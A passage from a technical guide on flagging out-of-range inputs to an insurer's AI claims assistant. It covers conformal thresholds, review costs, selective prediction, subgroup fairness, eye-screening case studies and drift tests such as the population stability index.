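|---|---|---|
| In-range claims flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Out-of-range claims flagged | 180 | 120 |
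| All flags | 670 | 218 |
| Flag precision | 27% | 55% |
| Out-of-range claims missed | 20 | 80 |

At the 5% threshold, almost three flags in four are false, although the check catches nine out-of-range claims in ten. The reason is the base rate, π, which is the share of all claims that are out of range. If d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

flag precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

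Here π is 2%. If the insurer had tested the same check on equal numbers of in-range and out-of-range claims, flag precision would have been 95%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on the claims inbox unless both have the same base rate.

The insurer may not know the base rate. It can estimate π from the share of claims that the check flags:

π = (share flagged − f) / (d − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

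But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the calibration set happened to give an actual false alarm rate of 5.7% instead of 5%, the formula would give a base rate of about 1.2%. Having claims handlers read a few hundred randomly chosen claims is slower but more dependable.

If the insurer scores claims in batches, it can limit the share of false flags directly. Bates and colleagues first turn each score into a conformal p-value:

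p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

A claim that outscores all 999 calibration claims gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m claims in the batch by p-value. It finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k claims with the lowest p-values. Here q is the share of flags that the insurer will allow to be false. If q is 20% and a day's batch has 450 claims, the procedure flags either no claims or at least three.

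Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. As before, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. The number of flags varies with the batch, which makes the reviewers' workload harder to plan.

### Pricing reviews and mistakes

To choose between the 5% and 1% thresholds, the insurer needs to put a price on its options. Suppose a review costs £20 and a wrong answer costs £400. If reviewers correct every error they see, reviewing a claim saves £400 multiplied by the chance that the assistant is wrong. This exceeds £20 when

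chance of error > 20 / 400 = 5%

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of in-range claims and 30% of out-of-range claims wrong. It would then make 196 + 60 = 256 mistakes a month, costing £102,400. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would prevent these mistakes but cost £200,000.

The 5% threshold sends 670 claims to review, at a cost of £13,400. Those claims contain an expected 63.8 errors (490 × 0.02 + 180 × 0.30), which would have cost £25,520, so the net saving is about £12,100 a month. The 1% threshold costs £4,360 in reviews and prevents about 38 errors that would have cost £15,184, for a net saving of about £10,800.

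On these figures, the 5% threshold is slightly better. Moving from the 1% threshold to the 5% threshold adds 452 reviews, and the assistant is wrong on 5.7% of those claims, barely above the break-even point. If a wrong answer cost less than about £350, or if reviewers caught fewer than about 87% of the errors, the 1% threshold would save more. The insurer probably doesn't know any of these numbers precisely, so it should test its own estimates in this way before relying on the comparison.

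Staffing may determine the threshold anyway. If the claims department can do only 300 reviews a month, it can't handle the 670 flags that the 5% threshold produces. Reviewing a random 300 of them would reduce the net saving to about £5,400, half the saving from the 1% threshold, which requires fewer reviews. Reviewing the 300 highest scores would be much better, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

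The 1% threshold uses 218 of the 300 reviews on average, which leaves a sensible margin. Random variation in the calibration set alone could add or remove about 30 false alarms a month. A threshold set to produce an average of 300 flags would overfill the queue about half the time.

### Turning a range score into a chance of error

The break-even rule requires a probability of error, which a range score does not provide. The Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 for a large sum and very few items can't be read directly as a probability. A conformal p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of in-range claims would look at least that unusual, not that the claim has a 1% chance of being in range. In the insurer's month, 45% of the claims with p-values of 0.01 or less are in range.

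The insurer can estimate how error varies with the score from cases where it knows both. Validation claims outside the reference set provide cases with low scores. For high scores, the insurer can run the assistant on flagged claims without sending the result, then compare each recommendation with the claims handler's decision. It should also have handlers check a random sample of unflagged live claims. Some of those are out-of-range claims that the check missed, and leaving them out would make low scores look safer than they are.

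It can then fit a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·s(x)

where p is the chance of error and the fit chooses a and b. Suppose the result is a = −4 and b = 0.8. The chance of error is then 1.8% at a score of 0, 5% at a score of 1.3 and 31% at a score of 4. With unlimited reviewers, the insurer would set the threshold at 1.3.

The regression can include several scores, such as a range score and the assistant's confidence. Kotte (2026) combined scores like this in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* to predict whether a language model's answer was acceptable, using separate cases to learn the combination and to set the threshold. The combination ranked answers only slightly better than single scores did.

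A fitted curve averages over the kinds of claim in the labelled data. If most of the high-scoring cases came from shops, the curve at high scores mainly shows how often the assistant errs on shop claims. At the same score, the assistant might be much less likely to err on a beehive letter and much more likely to err on a houseboat claim.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The break-even calculation is a case of a rule that Chow published in 1970. If declining to answer costs a fraction c of what an error costs, a classifier should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c of being right. For the insurer, c is 0.05, so the assistant should answer alone only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

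*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision with c = 0.2. The classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so the insurer's fitted curve has to be accurate near the 5% cutoff but can be rough elsewhere.

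The cost can also vary by input, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a wrong answer on a very large claim cost £4,000, the cutoff would be 0.5%. The assistant errs on 2% of ordinary in-range claims, so the insurer should review all such large claims, whatever their range scores.

PIC/S includes a loose form of the rule in its draft for drug factories. Under the draft, manufacturers should consider having a model return "undecided" instead of a prediction when its confidence score is very low. PIC/S doesn't suggest a cutoff.

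Chow's rule works if the probabilities are right, but a model's confidence may be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases where applying the rule to the model's own confidence rejects every input when the best policy accepts them all, or the reverse.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a mixture of in-range and out-of-range inputs. It rejects an input when

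r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · [π / (1 − π)] · g(x) > ε₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the model's error if the input is in range, and g(x) is the input's probability among out-of-range inputs divided by its probability among in-range ones. The other terms are the losses from rejecting an in-range input (ε₁), answering an out-of-range one (ε₂) and rejecting an out-of-range one (ε₃).

For the insurer, either kind of rejection costs £20, and answering an out-of-range claim costs 0.30 × £400 = £120 on average. The base rate gives π / (1 − π) = 1/49. For a typical in-range claim, r(x) is 0.02 × £400 = £8, so the rule becomes

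8 + 100 × g(x) / 49 > 20, or g(x) > 5.9

A letter that is 5.9 times more typical of out-of-range letters than of in-range ones has only an 11% chance of being out of range, because out-of-range letters are so rare. Its chance of error is 0.11 × 30% + 0.89 × 2%, or about 5%, which matches the break-even point. For a harder letter, with a 4% chance of error even if it is in range, the ratio g(x) needs to exceed only 2.

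The best decision about whether to accept an input uses both a range score and an estimate of the model's expected error. Franc and colleagues illustrated this on synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of in-range inputs and at most 20% of out-of-range ones. Combining the two gave an error rate of 13.3% on the accepted in-range inputs, compared with 15.7% for the range score alone, which was a likelihood ratio. Expected error alone couldn't meet the requirements. The combination and the likelihood ratio had the same AUROC, 0.88, so AUROC didn't reflect the difference in error rate.

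Researchers call the general approach selective prediction: the model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest, and what matters is the error rate on the inputs it answers. Kotte gives a simple minimum for how often a model must abstain. If its error rate over all inputs is μ and the target is α, it has to abstain on a share of at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In Kotte's example, a language model with an average error of 24% at picking out names in text must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to reduce the error to 10%. The insurer's assistant errs on 2.56% of claims, so reaching a target of 1% means holding back at least 158 of the 10,000 claims.

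That minimum assumes a score that finds the errors perfectly, and a range score doesn't. With the flagged claims removed, the error rate is 2.2% at the 1% threshold and 2.1% at the 5% threshold. Range checks don't lower the 2% error rate on in-range claims, so an insurer that needs a 1% error rate has to improve the assistant or add a score that predicts ordinary mistakes.

### Two thresholds instead of one

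A review isn't the only possible response to a high score. The system could slow down instead, for example by asking the claimant one more question before the assistant answers. Suppose this costs £4 and prevents 40% of errors. For a claim with a chance of error p, the expected costs are:

- answer at once: 400p
- slow down: 4 + 0.6 × 400p = 4 + 240p
- review: 20

Slowing down is cheaper than answering at once when p is above 2.5%, and review is cheaper than slowing down when p is above about 6.7%. These cutoffs correspond to range scores of about 0.4 and 1.7 on the earlier fitted curve. The cutoff for review has risen from 5% because slowing down costs less than review for some moderately risky claims.

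An intermediate step is worthwhile only if it costs less than the share of errors it prevents multiplied by the cost of a review, which here is 0.4 × £20 = £8. If the extra question costs £10, the insurer should use a single threshold.

An insurer without a fitted curve can use its 5% and 1% thresholds as the two levels. The system slows down for the 452 claims between them and sends the 218 claims above the 1% threshold to review. Slowing down prevents about 10 of the roughly 26 errors in those 452 claims, which is worth £4,134 and costs £1,808. The total net saving is about £13,200 a month, more than with either threshold alone, and the department stays within its limit of 300 reviews.

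The calculation depends on the 40% figure, which the insurer has to measure. If slowing down prevented fewer than about 17% of the errors in that middle group, it would cost more than it saved.

### When subgroups need their own thresholds

A check with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate for some kinds of input than for others. Suppose storm claims make up 10% of in-range claims and vary more than the rest, so the check flags 23% of them but 3% of the others. The overall rate is 0.10 × 23% + 0.90 × 3% = 5%, but a customer with storm damage is almost eight times as likely as other customers to wait for an unnecessary review.

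Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a remedy in which each group is calibrated separately. With 99 in-range storm claims in the calibration set, the storm threshold is the 95th smallest of their scores. The rank argument then applies within the group, as long as the system can identify a claim's group before applying the threshold.

Separate thresholds are less stable because each is based on a smaller group, so the rate for storm claims would typically be off by about 2.2 points instead of 0.7. They can also lower detection. Ordinary storm claims have high scores, so their threshold would be higher than the general one, and the letter about a beehive crushed by a falling tree might pass unflagged.

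The insurer should use separate thresholds for groups whose false alarm rates differ substantially, if each group has at least a hundred or so calibration claims. It can't keep splitting groups until each claim has its own guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction intervals. Without further assumptions, a method that guarantees its error rate at every value of a continuous feature must produce intervals of infinite average length.

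### Common errors

Thresholds often fail because someone used the same data twice. Suppose the insurer tries 20 scores on the same 100 business letters and keeps the one that catches the most. If every score truly catches 60%, and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to catch about 69% by luck alone. Choosing a score by its results on the calibration set can also invalidate the guarantee on false alarms. The insurer should choose the score on one set of claims, set the threshold on another and test it on a third. In its draft, PIC/S asks manufacturers to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times, which would reveal repeated use of a test set.

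Calibrating on unfiltered live traffic saves the handlers' time, but it raises the threshold and violates Bates and colleagues' assumption that the reference set is free of outliers. If the insurer sets a threshold that flags 1% of everything in its inbox, the check flags about 100 claims a month, so it can't catch more than half of the 200 out-of-range claims, however good the score is.

Removing the highest scores to clean the calibration set causes the opposite problem, because some in-range claims are unusual and the threshold has to allow for them. If the insurer discards the top 5% of in-range scores and then calibrates at 5% on the rest, the true false alarm rate is almost 10%. Handlers should use the coverage table to decide whether a claim belongs in the calibration set, without seeing its range score.

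False alarms also accumulate when the system runs many checks. If it scores ten parts of each claim, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, independent checks will together flag about 40% of in-range claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Lowering each check's rate to 0.5% keeps the total within 5% even if the checks are not independent, but each check then needs at least 199 calibration claims.

When the checks overlap heavily, that correction is stricter than necessary. The insurer can instead convert each score to its rank among one set of in-range claims, use the highest of the ten ranks as the combined score, and calibrate that score on a separate set.

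A threshold is valid only for the system that produced it. If the supplier of the embedding network releases a new version, all the distances may change. If they grow, the check will flag nearly every claim, and somebody will notice within the hour. But nobody may notice for months if they shrink, because the check will then flag almost none. The insurer should keep the text of its calibration letters as well as their scores, so that it can rescore them with the new version and reset the threshold the same day.

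Changing the assistant requires more work, even if the embedding network stays the same. The false alarm rate won't change, but the error rates of 2% and 30% may, and so may the validated range. PIC/S's draft would have manufacturers evaluate whether any change to the model, the system or the process calls for a retest, and justify any decision not to retest. Moving the assistant to different work can be just as damaging. Kotte used one dataset to set thresholds meant to keep a language model's error rate within a limit, then applied them to another dataset where the model's average error was above that limit. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers.

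## What to do with a flagged input

With two thresholds, the insurer has 452 claims a month to slow down and 218 to review. Both are sensible default responses, but the best response depends on what is unusual about a claim, and a range score measures only how unusual it is. A blurred photograph needs retaking, but even perfect photographs would not bring the bakery's claim any closer to the validated range.

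### Five responses

Letting the assistant answer and storing a warning with its recommendation takes the least work. This suits small departures from the validated range where a mistake costs little or is easy to reverse, such as a clear scan of a handwritten letter about a £60 bicycle. But if nobody reads the warnings, the insurer pays claims as it would without a check. Someone has to read at least a sample of them while there is still time to correct a payment.

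The system can also spend a little more time and computation on the flagged input. It can fetch more evidence, such as the policy record, run a second text-recognition program on a poor scan, or use a stronger or more specialised model. A second reading helps when the first may have failed by accident. If the two programs disagree about a date, the system has found a specific problem, but even if they agree, they may both have misread the same smudged digit. A stronger model needs its own test results on business claims, because otherwise the system is only passing the bakery letter to another untested model.

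More computation also does not supply missing evidence. If no document shows whether the ovens belonged to the household or the shop, a model that reasons for ten minutes still has to guess, and the extra reasoning may make its guess more persuasive without making it more accurate.

The third response is to ask for a better input, which works for faults that the sender can fix. For example, clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for damage called diabetic retinopathy, and graders call a photograph ungradable if it is too poor to judge. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports on 700 people photographed before and after drops widened their pupils. The share with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4%, and the share with two ungradable eyes fell from 12.0% to 1.1%.

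The request for a new input should name the fault. "Please photograph the whole receipt, including the date" is much more useful than "image rejected". But some senders can't supply a better input. A cataract can spoil every photograph, and a fire may have destroyed the receipts. Of 3,567 people in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* whose first screening images were ungradable, 28.4% had ungradable images at their next screening too. The Scottish programme can examine such patients with a microscope called a slit lamp instead. The insurer likewise needs to limit how often it asks, perhaps to once, and to have somewhere to send the claim afterwards.

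Passing the case to a person works when the tests did not cover that kind of case but someone at the insurer understands it. It fails if the reviewer knows no more than the model, as when a household claims handler has to value lost takings. Even experts miss things. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), retina specialists re-read every image that an AI system had graded at nine Thai clinics. The specialists caught 84.8% of the cases that threatened a patient's vision, while the system caught 91.4%.

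Waiting for human review can also make the sender less likely to act on the result. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomized 275 patients whom an AI system had marked for referral. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told only after a human had graded their images. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

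Refusal suits requests that have nothing to do with the service. Li and colleagues give the example of a shop's assistant for orders and returns that receives a request for medical advice. A takeaway menu in the claims inbox is a similar case. Refusing takes the insurer almost no effort, but it can be the most harmful response for the sender, who may take it for a final decision. If the letter contains a real claim, the insurer should keep it open and tell the customer who will handle it and by when.

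### One claim from flag to decision

Suppose the bakery letter outscores 993 of the 999 calibration claims. Its conformal p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.007, so it passes the 1% threshold and goes to review. The system first looks up the policy, which covers the contents of a first-floor flat. It then gives the claims handler a short sheet with the letter:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Out of range | Business premises: no test claims |
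| Also unusual | Lost takings: no validated claim includes lost income |
| In range | Typed letter in English; burst pipe; readable photographs |
| Nearest validated cases | Three burst-pipe claims for carpets and kitchen appliances in homes, with links |
| Missing fact | Were the carpet and ovens in the flat or the shop? |
| Action required | Decide which items the household policy covers; ring the claimant if necessary |
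| Due | In two working days |

The first entry is easy to produce if a range rule raised the flag, because each rule concerns a named feature. An embedding distance doesn't identify a feature, so the system can remove one sentence at a time from the letter, recompute the score, and highlight the sentence whose removal lowers it most. This is only a rough guide, because a letter that mentions the bakery in five places will score about the same after any one mention is removed.

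The sheet lists the three nearest cases so the handler can compare them with the claim. All three involve an oven in a family kitchen, so the handler can see at once that a claim involving two commercial ovens is different. Stating the required action is just as important. Without it, one handler might recheck every sum in the claim while another glances at the photographs and clicks "approve". The sheet leaves out the assistant's own recommendation because seeing it can influence the handler.

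The woman is claiming £600 for the carpet, £3,800 for the ovens and £4,500 for lost takings. The handler rings her and learns that the pipe burst in the flat's bathroom, and the water ruined the hall carpet and leaked through the ceiling onto the ovens. The household policy covers the carpet but excludes business equipment and income. The handler pays the £600 and opens a claim for the other £8,300 under the woman's separate shop policy.

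The system had also run the assistant on the letter without sending the result, and the assistant had recommended paying everything under the household policy. The handler marks the claim as out of range and the recommendation as wrong. Refusing to answer would also have avoided that mistake, but the woman would have had to wait for £600 the insurer owed her.

### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

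Flagging and rejection have been tested on real patients for several years in automated eye screening systems. Many of these systems first check whether a photograph is good enough to grade, which amounts to a range check on one dimension of the input, image quality.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google system by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Before the system, nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for a result. The system could in principle give one in under 10 minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

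Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected images. Editing inputs in response to any range check is worrying, because a brightened image might pass without showing any more of the retina.

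During the study, the team stopped automatically referring patients with ungradable images and instead had eye specialists review the images alongside the patients' medical records. The quality check stayed the same. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) credits the new procedure with reducing unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

Rejection rates depend heavily on the setting, even for the same system. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which became the first AI system US regulators authorized to diagnose without a clinician reading the image. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reported its later use at a German diabetes centre. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in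 India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined routine use of Google's system, ARDA, between 2019 and 2023.

| Study | System and setting | Rejected for image quality | Pupil-widening drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues | IDx-DR, 10 primary care sites | 33 of 852 patients (3.9%) | If needed |
| Poschkamp and colleagues | IDx-DR, one German centre | 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%) | Never |
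| Brant and colleagues | ARDA, 45 sites in India | 947 of 4,537 images (20.9%) | If all earlier photographs failed |

To reach its low figure, the trial gave operators four hours of training and used software that identified within seconds whether the field of view or the image quality was at fault. Even so, only 64.7% of patients completed the set of photographs on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed drops to dilate their pupils. The German centre used no drops and couldn't obtain the full set of images from another 7.8% of patients. Only two-thirds of its patients received a result from IDx-DR.

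Among the German patients with a result, the system detected 90% of those with more than mild disease. The figure was 53% when Poschkamp and colleagues included patients without a result. Both figures are useful, because the first measures accuracy on cases the check has accepted and the second shows how many sick patients the system identifies by itself. An insurer that reported accuracy only for unflagged claims would leave out the second figure.

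The same study allows a rough comparison between refusing and answering with a warning. A second system, RetCAD, flagged images from 7% of patients but scored them anyway. If doctors had examined everyone with a positive result or no usable result, IDx-DR would have sent them 900 patients and missed 2 severe cases. RetCAD would have sent 369 and missed 13, or sent 766 and missed 2 with a much lower referral threshold. A warning can therefore work about as well as a refusal if the system acts cautiously on the answer. But the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same patients, so it might do worse on new ones. The two systems also differ in other ways.

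Some rejections are unnecessary. Specialists considered only 596 of the 4,537 Indian images ungradable, so at least 351 of ARDA's 947 rejections were of images they could grade. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had made the check strict to protect diagnostic accuracy. But people who object to a rejection can be wrong. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that, in a sample of Thai images where the algorithm and local graders disagreed about gradability, independent adjudicators agreed with the algorithm 70.9% of the time.

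A check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an AI system in India accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, and the system had rejected only 4 of the 50. Nurses would not have complained about a check that rejected so few eyes, which is one reason a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a threshold is right.

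### When reviewers stop reading flags

Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to approve flagged claims automatically. Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has had this problem for decades. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But if overriding becomes a habit, clinicians may also override the rare important alert.

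The insurer's 5% threshold could easily produce such a habit. Of the 670 flags it raises, 490 are false, so there is about a 21% chance that the next five flags a handler sees will all be false. At the 1% threshold, the chance is about 2%.

Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two academic medical centres that used the same drug-interaction information. One showed alerts in tiers by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, though the 100% partly reflects software that didn't let clinicians proceed past a top-tier alert. The centres may also have differed in other ways, so the tiers may not explain the whole gap.

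The insurer should store warnings without interrupting anyone and put only claims that need a decision in the review queue. A claim with three odd documents should produce one sheet, not three flags. Each month, the insurer can also add a few old business claims whose answers a supervisor knows to the queue, and count how many the handlers catch. This measures attention directly, whereas a high approval rate could result from either careless reviewers or a poor check.

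### Who waits longer

Some customers are more likely than others to have their claims flagged unnecessarily. Suppose 1% of the insurer's claims come from people who write through an interpreter. A random sample of 2,000 validation claims would include about 20 of theirs. Even if the assistant made no mistakes on those 20, the insurer couldn't validate it for this group, because meeting the 5% error limit takes at least 59 claims with no mistakes. All claims from this group would then go to review, however well the assistant handles them.

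The problem can persist after a group has enough test claims. Suppose 60 of the validation claims come from one group and 1,940 from everyone else, and the two write differently enough that a letter's nearest neighbours usually come from its own group. The smaller group's letters then have fewer close neighbours. If both groups vary equally in ten independent directions, the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour is about (1,940/60)^(1/10) ≈ 1.4 times as large for the smaller group. A threshold that the insurer calibrated mostly on the larger group will therefore flag the smaller one too often. As with the storm claims, an overall false alarm rate of 5% can hide the difference.

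Eye screening shows similar differences between patient groups. ARDA rejected images from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of the others. Specialists also found more ungradable images among older patients, so software error doesn't fully explain the difference. *Retinograd-AI* tested an automated quality check for images of people with inherited eye diseases. The check rated 39.0% of images from patients under 15 as gradable, compared with 82.5% from those aged 30 to 50. The share was 67.7% for Asian and mixed patients and 80.2% for White patients.

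Such delays may affect people with a greater need for care. In a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* found that most risk factors for an ungradable image were also risk factors for the disease. Later records for 799 patients with ungradable images did not show a substantially higher rate of sight-threatening disease, but these patients had all gone for an examination within a year, and those who never went might have been different.

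A system that abstains when its own confidence is low can also harm a group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models decline their least confident answers on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy on the remaining answers rose in all five. On a sentence-comparison task, declining about half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases.

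Confident mistakes cause this. In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lung from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, including some not yet diagnosed. Declining uncertain cases removes some correct answers but leaves these errors in place. Likewise, if the assistant had learned to trust card receipts, it might confidently query honest claims from customers who pay in cash.

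Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which models were known to take such shortcuts, so the effect may be smaller in other datasets. They also studied confidence scores, not range scores. Using a range score is more likely to delay answers about members of a rare group, while using a confidence score may let through wrong answers about them.

The remedy they tested trains the model to reduce its error on the group it serves worst, using group labels during training. When models were about equally accurate for all groups at the start, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. In 2021, Lee, Bu and colleagues proposed another training method, which aims to make a given confidence score equally reliable across groups. An insurer that rents its model can make little use of either method, but it can collect extra test claims from small groups. If a group makes up 1% of claims, selecting 59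 of its claims is far easier than collecting the 5,900 random claims that would include that many. The insurer can also assign a reviewer to the affected group so that its claims don't wait in the general queue. Raising the threshold for a group is safe only if tests show that the assistant handles that group's claims well.

### What to log

The insurer can't find any of these problems without records of unflagged claims as well as flagged ones. For every claim, the system should store:

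- the date, the range scores, the thresholds and any rule that raised a flag
- the versions of the assistant, the embedding network and the reference set
- the response, including what the system looked up or requested, and whether this resolved the flag
- the reviewer's judgement on whether the claim was in range, and whether the assistant's recommendation was right
- the time the customer waited and the final outcome, including any appeal
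- the group details that the insurer may lawfully use to compare delays

The reviewer should record separate judgements about the range and the recommendation. The beehive letter was out of range although the assistant got it right, and a single box marked "flag useful?" would combine the two judgements. Under a related rule in PIC/S's draft for drug factories, a manufacturer that has tested a model less thoroughly because it relies on a human operator should keep records of the human review and monitor the operator's performance as it would any other manual process.

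The insurer can calculate flag precision directly from these records. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because at the 1% threshold the 80 missed claims are spread among 9,782 unflagged ones. A random check of 500 unflagged claims would find about four missed ones, and a count of four is consistent with about 20 to 200 missed claims in the month. The insurer should pool several months of these checks before concluding that one threshold catches more than another.

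## Detecting change across many inputs

In the insurer's validation set, 20 of the 2,000 claims concern garden fences that blew down, and the assistant got two of them wrong. These 20 claims are part of the storm-damage cell, which passed with four errors in 200 claims. Suppose a gale raises the share of fence claims from 1% to 20%. Each new letter closely resembles several of the old ones, so its range score is low and it passes the check. If the assistant gets 10% of fence claims and 1.9% of the others wrong, its error rate on in-range claims rises from 2% to 3.5%. On 9,800 claims, that is about 150 extra mistakes.

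None of these letters is strange, but together they differ from the claims the insurer used to measure accuracy. The 2% figure was an average over a particular mix, and the bound for storm damage assumed that future storm claims would be like the 200 in the test. The insurer has to compare whole groups of claims to notice drift, which is a change over time in the distribution of incoming inputs. The regular monitoring in PIC/S's draft for drug factories could be such a comparison.

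### Four tests for a batch

| Test | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | The share of inputs in each category | Fixed categories, none of them empty |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | The distribution of one quantity | A quantity with a natural order |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within and between two groups | Numerical features, such as embeddings |
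| Old-or-new classifier | Whether a model can tell the groups apart | Enough inputs to train and test a classifier |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one numeric feature at a time, such as the amount claimed, the length of a letter or the range score itself. For every value, the insurer calculates the share of old claims and the share of new claims at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Each feature needs its own test, so with 50 features the insurer would divide a 5% significance level by 50 and test each one at 0.1%.

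Maximum mean discrepancy handles all the features at once. It uses a function k that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two groups come from the same distribution, the three terms nearly cancel. The insurer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the value each time to see how large it could be by chance. Most of the computation comes from comparing pairs of claims, and 1,000 old and 1,000 new claims make about 2 million pairs.

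For the last test, the insurer trains a classifier on half of the old and half of the new claims, then tests it on the rest. With 200 held-out claims, half of them new, guessing would get about 100 right. At least 113 correct answers would be significant evidence of a change. The classifier also ranks claims by how new they look, so a claims handler can read the top few and perhaps see what has changed.

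### The stability index and its marks

Banks use the population stability index to check whether their loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. For old shares q and new shares p,

index = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose 50% of the validation claims were for less than £500, 30% were for £500 to £2,000, and 20% were for more than £2,000. Last month the shares were 35%, 30% and 35%. The first band contributes −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.0535, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.0839, so the index is 0.14.

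By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example published in 1994 by Lewis, who also named the index. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

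Whether an index value indicates a change depends on the number of inputs. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the sample size n approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. With three categories, the product exceeds 6 by chance about 5% of the time, which corresponds to an index above 0.12 for 50 claims or above 0.0006 for 10,000. An index of 0.14 is therefore barely significant for 50 claims but overwhelming evidence of change for 10,000.

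Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from ten equally common categories. With 50 inputs and no change, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of samples. With 500 inputs and a real change, it passed 0.25 in 0.03% of samples. The false alarms are a serious fault. Missing the change is less serious because its true index was 0.10, which warrants only a closer look even by Lewis's thresholds.

Replacing the marks with a significance test creates the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although a change this small would matter to hardly any bank.

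It is better to decide beforehand how much change is tolerable, then test whether the actual change exceeds it. Potgieter and colleagues do this by limiting how far any category's share may move. If no share moves by more than δ, the overall error rate can't change by more than δ times the sum of the categories' error rates. For three categories with error rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, a limit of five percentage points keeps the change within 0.35 points. This assumes that the error rate within each category stays the same, which fails if one category comes to consist mostly of fences.

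Two alternatives in the review are easier to explain to a manager. The first, the overlap, adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category, which here gives 35 + 30 + 20 = 85%. The second averages the standardized change in each category, which gives 0.225. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. By that standard, the insurer's change matters more than the stability index indicates.

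The stability index also fails when a category is empty in one of the groups, because the logarithm becomes infinite. The validation set contains no business claims, so a single claim from a bakery would make the index infinite. The insurer should count such claims separately.

### How many inputs a test needs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two sets of small images. They changed the data by adding noise, rotating or shifting images, altering images adversarially, or removing examples of one class. They also varied how many images each change affected. The table shows the share of changes each method detected at a 5% significance level.

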